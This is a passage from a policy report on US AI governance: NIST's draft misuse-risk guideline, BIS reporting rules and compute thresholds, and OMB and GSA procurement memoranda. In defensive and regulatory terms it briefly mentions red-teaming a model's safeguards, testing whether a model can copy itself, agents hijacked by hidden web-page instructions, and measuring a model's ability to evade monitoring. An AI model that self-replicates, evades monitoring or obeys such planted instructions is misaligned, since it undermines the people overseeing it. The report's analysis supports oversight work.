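3. **Prevent theft.** Protect the weights, and adjust or halt development if the risk of theft is too high.
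4. **Measure the risk.** Test for dangerous capabilities, and have red teams try to get past the model's safeguards.
5. **Manage the risk before deployment.** Give people more access to the model only when the risk is within the organization's own tolerance. Otherwise, consider modifying, delaying or canceling the deployment.
6. **Watch for misuse after deployment.** Monitor use, prepare for incidents, protect employees who report problems, and promise not to sue outside researchers who test the model in good faith.
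7. **Be transparent.** Publish regular reports, and send accounts of misuse to incident databases.

Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of documents that would show whether a developer had followed it. Practice 4.2, on red-teaming, bears most directly on what Biden had ordered. Under this practice, if a company wants to claim that criminals could not use its model to break into hospital networks, it would have a red team try to do so and check that the team fails.

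A failed attack by a red team proves little if the team was weak, so NIST added conditions. The company should use independent outside experts and give them at least as much information as a real attacker would have. It should compare the team's skills, time and resources with those of actual criminals. If the team has less, the company can make its task easier, for example by giving it extra access to the model. The company should also find the lowest level of access at which the attack succeeds, from an ordinary online connection to full possession of the weights.

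NIST listed seven challenges that limit this work. One was that a high score on an inexpensive test may not predict performance in more realistic conditions. NIST also described methods for evaluating safeguards as "nascent", and noted that a would-be attacker may have better tools than an AI model, or may lack the materials and equipment that an attack requires.

### The objections

The sharpest dispute was over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written for the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, Jung (2024) called the draft "inherently hostile" to this way of releasing models. Some of the draft's practices, such as preventing theft, make no sense for weights that are already public, and others are impossible because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people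 have copied to their own computers. Jung argued that Objective 5 would push developers toward keeping their models closed.

Jung compared the draft with a report that NTIA published four days later. NTIA recommended judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. For instance, releasing a model adds little risk if a criminal can get the same information from a search engine. NTIA also weighed the marginal benefits, such as wider access to research. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out restrictions in the future. In Jung's view, two agencies in the same department, working under the same order, had taken "irreconcilable positions".

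This overstates the conflict. Jung wrote that NIST mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote on the last page, but Practice 2.1 tells developers to "weigh potential benefits against the misuse risks" when setting their thresholds. Practice 1.2 tells them to compare the model's help to an attacker with the help available from other models and digital tools, which is a marginal risk comparison, although the practice doesn't call it that. Jung's point about Objective 5 was better supported, because its wording made acceptable risk a condition of releasing weights and did not mention benefits there.

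Many others shared his concern. A research fellow whose comment the Mercatus Center (2024) published was disappointed to see open-source AI treated as an "inconvenient afterthought". The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft but asked NIST to tailor it to both open and closed models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NIST AI 800-1 Initial Public Draft* (2024) also called for the marginal risk standard. It said the draft lacked specific guidance on red-teaming, though Practice 4.2 has nine recommendations on the subject.

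GovAI researchers wanted more caution about open weights. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues recommended that developers not release the weights of models "more capable than all existing models", because users can remove the safeguards from open models and nobody can reverse a release. They accepted that open models help research, allow outside oversight and spread control more widely.

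The other main complaint was the burden on smaller developers. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and open-source AI tools, said the practices disproportionately burdened everyone outside "the small handful of very large AI companies". A volunteer project may have no central office to monitor use or run an incident drill. Several groups may have built different parts of the model, and users may later change it without telling the developers. Mozilla asked for tiers of requirements based on a project's size or impact, but admitted that lighter requirements for some developers could add risk.

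Schuett and colleagues also wanted tiers, but based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers who used more than 10^26 operations, the figure in the 2023 order, would follow the most extensive practices. They would also prepare a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Other developers could follow a lighter version of the practices.

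Of the two proposals, GovAI's better fits the guideline's purpose. The harm from a misused model depends on what the model can do, and a small organization can release a dangerous one. Computing power is only a rough proxy for capability, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledged, but it is easier to check than "impact". They also showed why some kind of tiering was necessary. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the technical part of the order's definition, such as having tens of billions of parameters, but thought that few, if any, posed serious risks.

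The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, pointed out in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that lawmakers had begun to write NIST's voluntary guidance into statutes, as in Colorado. It argued that NIST should therefore draft each practice as if a regulator might one day require it. SIIA also suggested labeling a practice "aspirational" where no technical guidance yet existed on how to carry it out.

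### What NIST changed

NIST published the second draft on January 15, 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main revisions. They include new appendices on measuring risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse. Comparing the two drafts with the comments gives a fuller picture:

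| Request | Who made it | What the second draft has |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models by marginal risk | Jung, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, SIIA | A statement that the guideline applies to the additional risk a model introduces |
| Separate guidelines for open and closed models | Jung | One document, with changes for open models |
| Mention open-source repositories in the definition of "distribution channel" | Mozilla | The definition now includes them |
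| Tiers based on size, impact or computing power | Mozilla, Schuett and colleagues | No tiers in the main text; a sentence saying that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources |
| Cover other companies in the supply chain | SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Schuett and colleagues | A new section on eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
| Rely less on thresholds for the overall level of risk | Schuett and colleagues | Developers match each dangerous capability to suitable safeguards |
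| Admit that some practices are not yet feasible | SIIA | A footnote saying that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully |

Under the first draft's approach to thresholds, a company had to estimate the probability and severity of harm and compare the result with a limit. Schuett and colleagues objected that such estimates are still too unreliable to guide decisions about releasing a model. It is easier to test whether a model can do something specific, such as find and exploit a flaw in a certain kind of software, and to decide beforehand what protection that ability would require. NIST adopted this approach, which several large developers already used, in Practice 2.1 of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

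For open models, NIST softened several passages. It now recommends protecting a model from unauthorized access only "if necessary". Objective 5 no longer makes acceptable risk an explicit condition of releasing weights. Instead, developers should base deployment decisions on how well their safeguards work. If they cannot manage the risk, they should consider modifying or delaying the deployment; that practice no longer includes the option of canceling it. NIST also suggests releasing a model in stages, first through an online service and only later as downloadable weights. This is a sensible compromise because the developer can learn how people misuse the model while it is still possible to withdraw it.

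Some other changes weakened outside scrutiny, and NIST's summary does not mention them. In the first draft, NIST recommended relying on red teams of outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" of the developer. The second draft makes independence one of several factors to consider when choosing a team. The first draft also recommended disclosing risk management practices to independent recipients who could hold the company to account, for example by making its failings public. The second instead recommends sharing this information with other developers and businesses "to advance the science of AI safety". IAPS had asked for stronger independence a year earlier, but SIIA and the Chamber had warned that publishing details could help attackers, and SIIA added that companies feared legal liability.

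That warning justifies keeping some details from the public, but it does not explain why NIST dropped the independent recipients, since a company can share sensitive material confidentially with an outside reviewer.

### A draft that outlived its order

President Trump revoked the 2023 order five days after NIST released the second draft, but the consultation continued until March 15. Groups were still replying that week, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

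Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation worldwide, records that the consultation closed. Werner (2024), in the news article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (updated March 2026), describes AI 800-1 as still an active initiative in August 2025. There is no known final version. Developers can use the draft, but a buyer or legislator who wants to cite a stable text has more reason to choose the finished AI RMF.

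### How this differs from making a rule

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual procedure for binding federal rules, an agency must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule. If it ignores an important objection, an affected company can ask a court to set the rule aside.

NIST did not have to reply to those who answered its RFI. It could have read all 242 submissions and used none of them. Publishing a draft gives people a text to criticize, but NIST still does not have to reply. If AI 800-1 had been a proposed rule, NIST would probably have had to explain in writing why it departed from NTIA's approach to open models and why it later dropped the recommendation on independent recipients. Instead, it summarized its revisions in five bullet points on a web page. A court would be unlikely to review the guideline, because NIST cannot enforce it against anyone.

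The informal process is fast, which suits a field where a text can go out of date within a year. It works less well if a legislature later makes the text binding. Companies would then have to follow a text even though NIST never had to answer their objections to it, although they could raise those objections again with the legislature.

Commenting is free, but writing a useful comment takes a lot of time. NIST said it was especially interested in "specific and actionable" information. Unlike most nurses or artists, trade associations and think tanks have staff who can write 25 pages of that in six weeks. SIIA, GovAI, the Chamber, the Center for Data Innovation and the Johns Hopkins center all answered both the RFI and at least one round on AI 800-1. Some organizations also had another way to reach NIST. GovAI belonged to a consortium that CAISI had set up, and Schuett sat on the task force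 that SIIA wanted NIST to consult before finishing the guideline.

NIST said the comments "meaningfully strengthened" the guideline. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, also welcomed changes that matched its earlier feedback.

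All three had reasons to say so, and several groups had often asked for the same thing, so it is rarely possible to credit any one of them. NIST may have wanted to align the guideline with NTIA's report anyway. But the drafts are good evidence that the comments as a whole mattered, because the new wording matches specific requests too often for coincidence, including the open-source repositories in Mozilla's suggested definition.

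### Requests for comment in 2025 and 2026

The White House held the largest consultation of this period. In February 2025, its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what an AI Action Plan should contain. People could comment on any AI policy, from data centers to export controls, and more than 10,000 did. Comments closed on March 15, the same day as the second round of comments on AI 800-1. The administration published the plan in July.

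In January 2026 CAISI returned to technical questions with an RFI on the security of AI agents, systems that can take actions such as browsing websites or running code. CAISI asked which threats are particular to agents, such as instructions hidden in a web page that hijack an agent reading it. It also asked how developers can measure an agent's security and limit what it can do. Replies were due on March 9. Also in January, CAISI published a draft for comment, AI 800-2, on how to run automated benchmark tests of language models and report the results.

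## The binding part of the 2023 order: reporting on large training runs

All the documents that NIST wrote under the 2023 order were voluntary for companies, but section 4.2 of the order was binding. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the largest AI models to report to the government, and it named NIST's red-teaming guidance as the basis for part of those reports.

### What companies had to report

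President Biden gave the Secretary 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose duties on two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Under the text issued by the Executive Office of the President, they had to keep the government informed about:

- **Training:** their current and planned work on such models, and how they protect it against sophisticated attackers
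- **Weights:** who owns and holds the model's weights, and how the company secures them
- **Red-team results:** how the model performed in testing, and what the company did to make it safer

The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report where it was and how much computing power it had, even if they trained no models themselves.

Biden's authority for this came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information, and such a demand is binding because a person who willfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

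The work went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department best known for export controls. On January 26, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Act keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. Developers could therefore give BIS confidential information that they could not give NIST, which refused confidential submissions in response to its request for information that winter. Because the answers are confidential, outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

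### The link to NIST's guidance

The red-team results were supposed to come from tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1(a)(ii). That guidance did not exist yet, so Biden added an interim rule. Until NIST produced it, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

- whether the model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
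- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it can copy or spread itself

The interim rule did not require testing, so a company that had done no red-teaming on these subjects could truthfully report that it had no results. The permanent wording is less clear because it seems to assume that developers would test their models in the way NIST recommended, but it appears in a list of information to report. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run a test, reach a certain score or wait for approval. A developer could have reported that its model gave red-teamers serious help with a biological weapon, released the model the next day and still complied with the section.

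Disclosure can still change behavior. A company might test more to avoid telling the Commerce Department that it had tested nothing. NIST's guidance could also have made the reports comparable. If one company gives outside experts two months to attack a model and another gives its own staff two days, "the attack failed" means something different in each report. Common guidance on red-team strength would have helped officials tell the difference.

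The interim rule probably applied until President Trump revoked the order, because AI 800-1, the guideline that NIST wrote for the red-teaming assignment, was still a draft at that point.

Biden had planned a stronger link between NIST's guidance and binding rules for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Section 4.3 told the Secretary of Homeland Security to build the AI RMF into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. White House officials then had to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". Harris and Jaikaran give the deadline for those steps as December 23, 2024, four weeks before the revocation.

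### The thresholds

The order left it to the Secretary to define which models and clusters were large enough to report. Until she did, these figures applied:

- **General models:** more than 10^26 operations used in training, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication
- **Biological models:** more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure, for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data
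- **Clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in one data center and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second

The general and cluster figures fit together. Chips rarely reach their theoretical maximum, because they spend time waiting for data. Suppose that a cluster exactly at the threshold runs at 40% of its maximum, a realistic rate for training a large model:

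1. Its actual speed is 0.4 × 10^20, or 4 × 10^19, operations per second.
2. To perform 10^26 operations, it needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds.
3. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the training run takes about 29 days.

A cluster of reportable size could train a reportable model in about a month. It would pass the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data in about 42 minutes.

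The thresholds are a proxy for dangerous abilities, which nobody can test for until the model exists. A developer can estimate beforehand how many operations a training run will take.

In early 2024, the general threshold covered almost no models. Harris and Jaikaran noted that it was higher than the amount of computing used to train most models then in use, and cited researchers who said no model trained by then had reached it.

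### The proposed rule of September 2024

The January survey was a single request. To get regular reports, BIS began notice-and-comment rulemaking on September 11, when it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) and gave the public 30 days to comment.

Under the proposal, a company planning to begin a training run above the threshold in August would have had to email BIS by April 15, because each quarterly notice had to cover plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct them. It would have had another seven days to answer any follow-up questions, unless BIS granted more time. In each of the seven quarters after its last reportable activity, the company would have had to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

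BIS kept the headline figure of 10^26 but changed several details:

| Subject | 2023 order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts toward 10^26 | Computing power used to train the model | Computing power used in a training run |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
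| Cluster's location | One data center | No such condition |
| Basis for red-team results | NIST guidance, once it existed | "Relevant" testing, with no mention of NIST |

The last change cut the link between the reporting duty and NIST. BIS gave no reason for it, but may not have wanted the rule to depend on AI 800-1, which was still in its first draft. BIS could still have asked in its questions whether a company had followed NIST's guidance. But the rule itself would have left each company to choose its tests, so the results would have been hard to compare.

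The first change could also have affected whether a model passed the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 3 × 10^25 in a later stage to improve its reasoning. The model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it passes the order's threshold. If each stage counts as a separate "training run", neither passes the proposed rule's threshold. BIS defined training to include both early and later stages, but did not say whether to add them together.

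BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, thought this far too low, and CCIA (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter. The true figure may well have been higher, but even ten times the estimate would have required fewer than two full-time employees at each company, a small burden for a business that can afford a training run of this size.

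Other groups objected to the method or wanted more information. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) criticized thresholds based on computing power. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, asked BIS in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024) to expand the reports so they would represent red-team results and safety practices more accurately. It also proposed a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for AI company workers. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also recommended a voluntary channel for staff and third parties.

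BIS proposed no inspections, so it would have relied on companies to describe their own tests honestly. A channel for workers would have addressed this weakness, because employees would have been best placed to notice an omission.

A separate proposal to carry out section 4.2(c) of the order would have made American cloud companies report when foreign customers used their computers to train large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for this requirement, not the Defense Production Act. The proposal drew 522 comments, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

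### Did the Defense Production Act allow this?

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where it is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration of" the Act. This power includes "industry studies" of whether American industry can support the national defense. The legal dispute is over whether these words cover permanent reporting by AI developers.

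One objection is that the Act is about supplying the national defense, while several of Biden's reporting duties look like public safety regulation. For example, a company's test of whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a pathogen gives little information about whether the Army can buy the supplies it needs. The Commerce Department's own announcement supports this objection, because in it the Bureau of Industry and Security called the information vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

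BIS replied that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know who is building advanced models and whether defense suppliers will be able to use them. It added that an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in military equipment, and that an enemy could disable or manipulate an insecure one. BIS also argued that tests for dangerous capabilities show what adversaries might do with a model, and therefore whether defense suppliers need new investment to counter those uses. The Act's definition of national defense includes "homeland security", which gives some support to this last argument.

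These replies are convincing for training plans, security and reliability. They are weaker for the biological tests, where BIS needed more steps to connect a company's results to the needs of defense suppliers. BIS made its position harder to defend by adding a broad fourth category, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models, and stating that the order mandated it, when the order lists only three categories.

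The other objection is that a "study" normally has a beginning and an end. BIS has long used this power to survey particular industries, often at the request of the military or another agency, but the proposed rule would have required reports every quarter with no final date.

The statute's text supports BIS on this point. It separately allows the president to require "reports and the keeping of such records", and it says the power "includes" studies, so studies are only one example of what he can demand. A single survey would also soon be out of date in an industry that changes as fast as AI, which is why BIS argued that it needed an "ongoing assessment". BIS could have strengthened its case by setting an end date and renewing the reporting requirement only if the reports proved useful.

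Trump revoked the order before any court had decided the question. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and there is no known final version.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. BIS's authority to use the Act came from a separate order that President Obama signed in 2012. A later administration that wanted similar reports could rely on the same reading of the Act and would face the same objections.

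### Does 10^26 still make sense?

The largest models have now passed the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, in a December 2026 Our World in Data chart based on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. That is more than nine times the threshold, and the cluster in the earlier example would need about nine months to do it. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

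Other highly capable models fall below the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on how the company trains its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to better algorithms, which let a developer get more from the same computing power.

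Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure covers all of training, not just the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The word "most" still allows for exceptions, and a reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations.

If BIS had finished its rule without changing the training threshold, that threshold would not have required Anthropic to report most of its 2026 models. The cluster threshold might still have required some developers to report, though it is unclear whether a company that rents computing power from a cloud provider "possesses" a cluster. A less efficient developer would have had to report a weaker model because it took more operations to train.

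Biden anticipated part of this problem by telling the Secretary to update the thresholds regularly. But a lower threshold would also cover smaller developers and older kinds of models that pose little risk. Because developers differ so much in efficiency, no single threshold can separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

Kaplan's data also show how much a model can improve after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability because of later training. A rule that counted each stage separately could therefore miss some of the most important training.

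Kaplan proposed looking at a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems, instead of relying on a single measure. He was writing about voluntary limits on AI development, but the idea also suits red-team reports because it focuses on what a model can do. It would work less well for advance notice, because officials who want to hear about a model six months before training starts cannot wait for its test results. They would still need a computing threshold, and someone would have to update it regularly.

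## How guidance becomes mandatory for federal agencies and their suppliers

The proposed reporting rule would have bound AI developers directly, so it needed the authority of the Defense Production Act. The government needs much less authority to set rules for its own offices and for what they buy. The president, Congress or OMB can tell agencies to apply a NIST document, with no change to its text, and a supplier that signs a contract containing the document has to comply or risk losing the work.

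Presidents and OMB made voluntary NIST guidance mandatory in cybersecurity before anyone tried to do the same with AI. One attempt bound only agencies, and the other extended to their suppliers until OMB reversed it.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. Federal agencies could use it too, but the Obama administration did not explicitly direct them to, according to the Congressional Research Service.

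In May 2017, President Trump ordered each agency head to manage cybersecurity risk with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, or its successor, and to send a risk management report to OMB and the Department of Homeland Security within 90 days. His homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, said agencies would now "practice what we preach", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

Making the framework mandatory for agencies changed less than it might seem, because the framework sets no minimum level of security. Each organization chooses its own target and works toward it, so two agencies could both use the framework and end up with very different levels of security. The required report probably mattered more, because each agency head had to document the agency's security choices for OMB. Private companies remained free to ignore the framework.

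Trump's order also covers successor documents, so NIST can update the framework without waiting for a new order. But this means NIST can change what agencies must do by revising a voluntary text.

### Secure software: from advice to requirement and back

The second precedent is the Secure Software Development Framework, which NIST first published in 2020 and revised after President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity. In 2022, OMB memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers before using certain products. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote a standard version of the statement, the "Common Form", according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

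A company that sold payroll software to an agency had to attest that it followed secure development practices based on NIST's guidance. A false statement to the government can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit, so signing the attestation created a legal risk that the guidance alone did not.

The Biden administration also wanted to put the form into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. The Trump administration dropped that plan, according to *Software De-Simplified* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Then, on January 23, 2026, OMB Director Russell Vought rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called the attestation process "unproven and burdensome" and said it neglected the threat from insecure hardware.

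Each agency now sets its own requirements. It may still use the form, ask for a list of a product's software components, or consult NIST's framework. The law firm Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the earlier work as "discretionary resources". NIST's secure software practices are therefore voluntary again for suppliers, unless an agency makes them a condition of sale.

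Vought had a point about self-attestation, which relies on companies to judge their own work. But his two-page memorandum gave no data to show that the process had failed. A supplier may also now face different demands from each agency it sells to. If the self-attestation form had already been in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government would normally have needed a new rulemaking to remove it.

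The reversal also affects AI, because SP 800-218A, NIST's guidance on protecting model weights and training data, is a companion to the same framework. Without the attestation requirement, the government no longer has an obvious way to make SP 800-218A a condition of sale across all agencies.

### OMB's AI memoranda

OMB's power over agencies' use of AI rests on statutes as well as executive orders. The Congressional Research Service lists two such statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum to agencies on their AI policies. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required OMB to find a way to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data.

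OMB published its first draft on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his order on AI. It received 208 comments and, unlike NIST, answered the main ones in writing. One commenter doubted that OMB could force agencies to stop using AI that broke its rules. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), citing both acts and its older authority over government information technology.

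OMB's final memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), numbered M-24-10, gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices for AI that affects people's safety or rights, or stop using that AI.

After Trump revoked the 2023 order, Vought replaced this policy with two memoranda on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) covers agencies' use of AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) covers their purchases of it.

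| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) | M-25-22 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum practices | Nine for AI affecting safety or rights, and six more where it affects rights | Seven for "high-impact" AI | Contracts must ensure compliance with M-25-21 |
| Testing before use | Test in a real-world context; do not use the AI unless results show that it works and that risks are under control | Test before deployment and prepare plans to reduce risks | Test products on offer as far as practicable |
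| Waivers | An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after a written risk assessment | The same, plus an exemption for small pilot programs | No separate waiver process |
| Contract terms | Recommended | Recommended | Required |
| NIST | Agencies "encouraged" to use its work | No mention | No mention |

AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, for example on someone's civil rights, health or access to housing. Vought kept much of the earlier policy for these systems. Agencies must still assess the likely impact, monitor the system, train its operators and keep people in charge. They must also offer people a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

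However, he dropped the separate duties to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, to let them opt out in favor of a human where practicable, and to test whether a system works worse for some demographic groups. Agencies must still document possible effects on civil rights, but they can describe a risk of discrimination without measuring it.

Vought also set a new deadline of April 3, 2026. An agency that had missed the first deadline therefore gained 16 months.

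Vought could also apply M-25-21 to independent regulatory agencies, which the 2023 order had left out, because the two statutes cover them.

### Where the memoranda mention NIST

Even M-24-10 did not make the AI RMF mandatory. OMB encouraged agencies to add practices from it "as appropriate", alongside international standards and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. For generative AI, it also encouraged agencies to write NIST standards developed under the 2023 order into their contracts. A footnote cited NIST's classification of attacks on machine-learning systems.

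A few commenters asked OMB to incorporate the AI RMF. OMB replied that the memorandum already encouraged agencies to supplement its baseline with NIST's practices. Because the memorandum only encouraged this, an agency could comply fully without consulting the framework.

NIST's ideas had more influence than these citations suggest. In the 2023 order, Biden told OMB to require practices derived from the AI RMF and the Blueprint, such as assessing data quality and monitoring systems after deployment. OMB rewrote these practices as its own requirements, so agencies had to follow OMB's version, not NIST's. M-25-21 still requires monitoring and data assessment, though Vought did not credit NIST for them.

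This approach makes compliance easier to check than it is under the 2017 order on cybersecurity. An auditor can ask to see an impact assessment that had to be completed before deployment. An instruction to "use the framework" is harder to check because users decide so much about how to apply it. But OMB has to keep the rewritten requirements current, since they do not change when NIST updates its framework.

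### How the requirements reach suppliers

M-25-22 applies to contracts that follow from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews them after that date. Suppose that an agency wants software to flag suspicious claims for benefits. OMB presumes that detecting benefit fraud is a high-impact use, so the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agency tells bidders, where practicable, that the use is high-impact and what documents it will need for its impact assessment.
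2. It tests the competing products as far as practicable, ideally in conditions close to those of its own network.
3. It signs a contract that secures compliance with the practices in M-25-21 and gives it the access and time to keep testing, for example every quarter.
4. If the software later falls short of the minimum practices and the agency cannot fix this, it has to stop using it.

Vought told agencies to run these tests on their own data and to keep the data from the vendor, which could otherwise train its model to do well on the test. He also allowed vendors to run the tests themselves if the agency watched closely and got enough detail to check the results. The contract must bar the vendor from using non-public agency data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.

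Other terms are optional. Agencies "should consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features, for instance, and OMB only encourages them to require a vendor to go back to an earlier version when a new one performs badly. These terms may matter as much as the mandatory ones, because developers update their models often and an agency may learn little about the current version from a test of last quarter's.

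The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that AI guidance added to ordinary procurement rules can be hard for agencies and vendors to follow. In particular, it was unclear when in a purchase the agency should assess risks.

A standard clause could simplify this. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, began drafting one and asked for comments. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a revised version, including its possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

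GSA issued the clause around October 1, 2026, before completing a formal rulemaking. It used a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from the usual acquisition rules (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The text included some changes that industry groups had requested. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives the effective date as October 19. Some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

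### "Unbiased AI" as a contract term

OMB's strictest contract rules for AI concern political bias. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to the large language models that agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), numbered M-26-04, contains the instructions to agencies. It came out on December 11, three weeks after it was due.

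The order contains two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

Every new solicitation for a language model must include terms on both principles, whatever the agency plans to do with the model. By contrast, the minimum practices in M-25-21 depend on the use. At a minimum, an agency must request:

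- the developer's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Developers commonly publish most of this already. An agency can ask for more, such as the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, the results of bias tests, or any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

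He also told agencies to identify these requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". If a vendor breaks them and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can then terminate the contract for default. M-25-22 prescribes no comparable penalty for a vendor whose product fails a safety test, though an agency could negotiate one.

M-26-04 does not mention NIST or set a common test. One method Vought suggested is to give a model pairs of prompts on political topics, such as requests for the best case for a tax cut and the best case against it, and compare the answers. But he did not say how large a difference would count as bias, so two agencies could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The vendor could then lose a contract with one of them. NIST could develop a shared method of measurement. M-26-04 does not prevent this, because Vought excluded the development of general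 testing standards from its scope.

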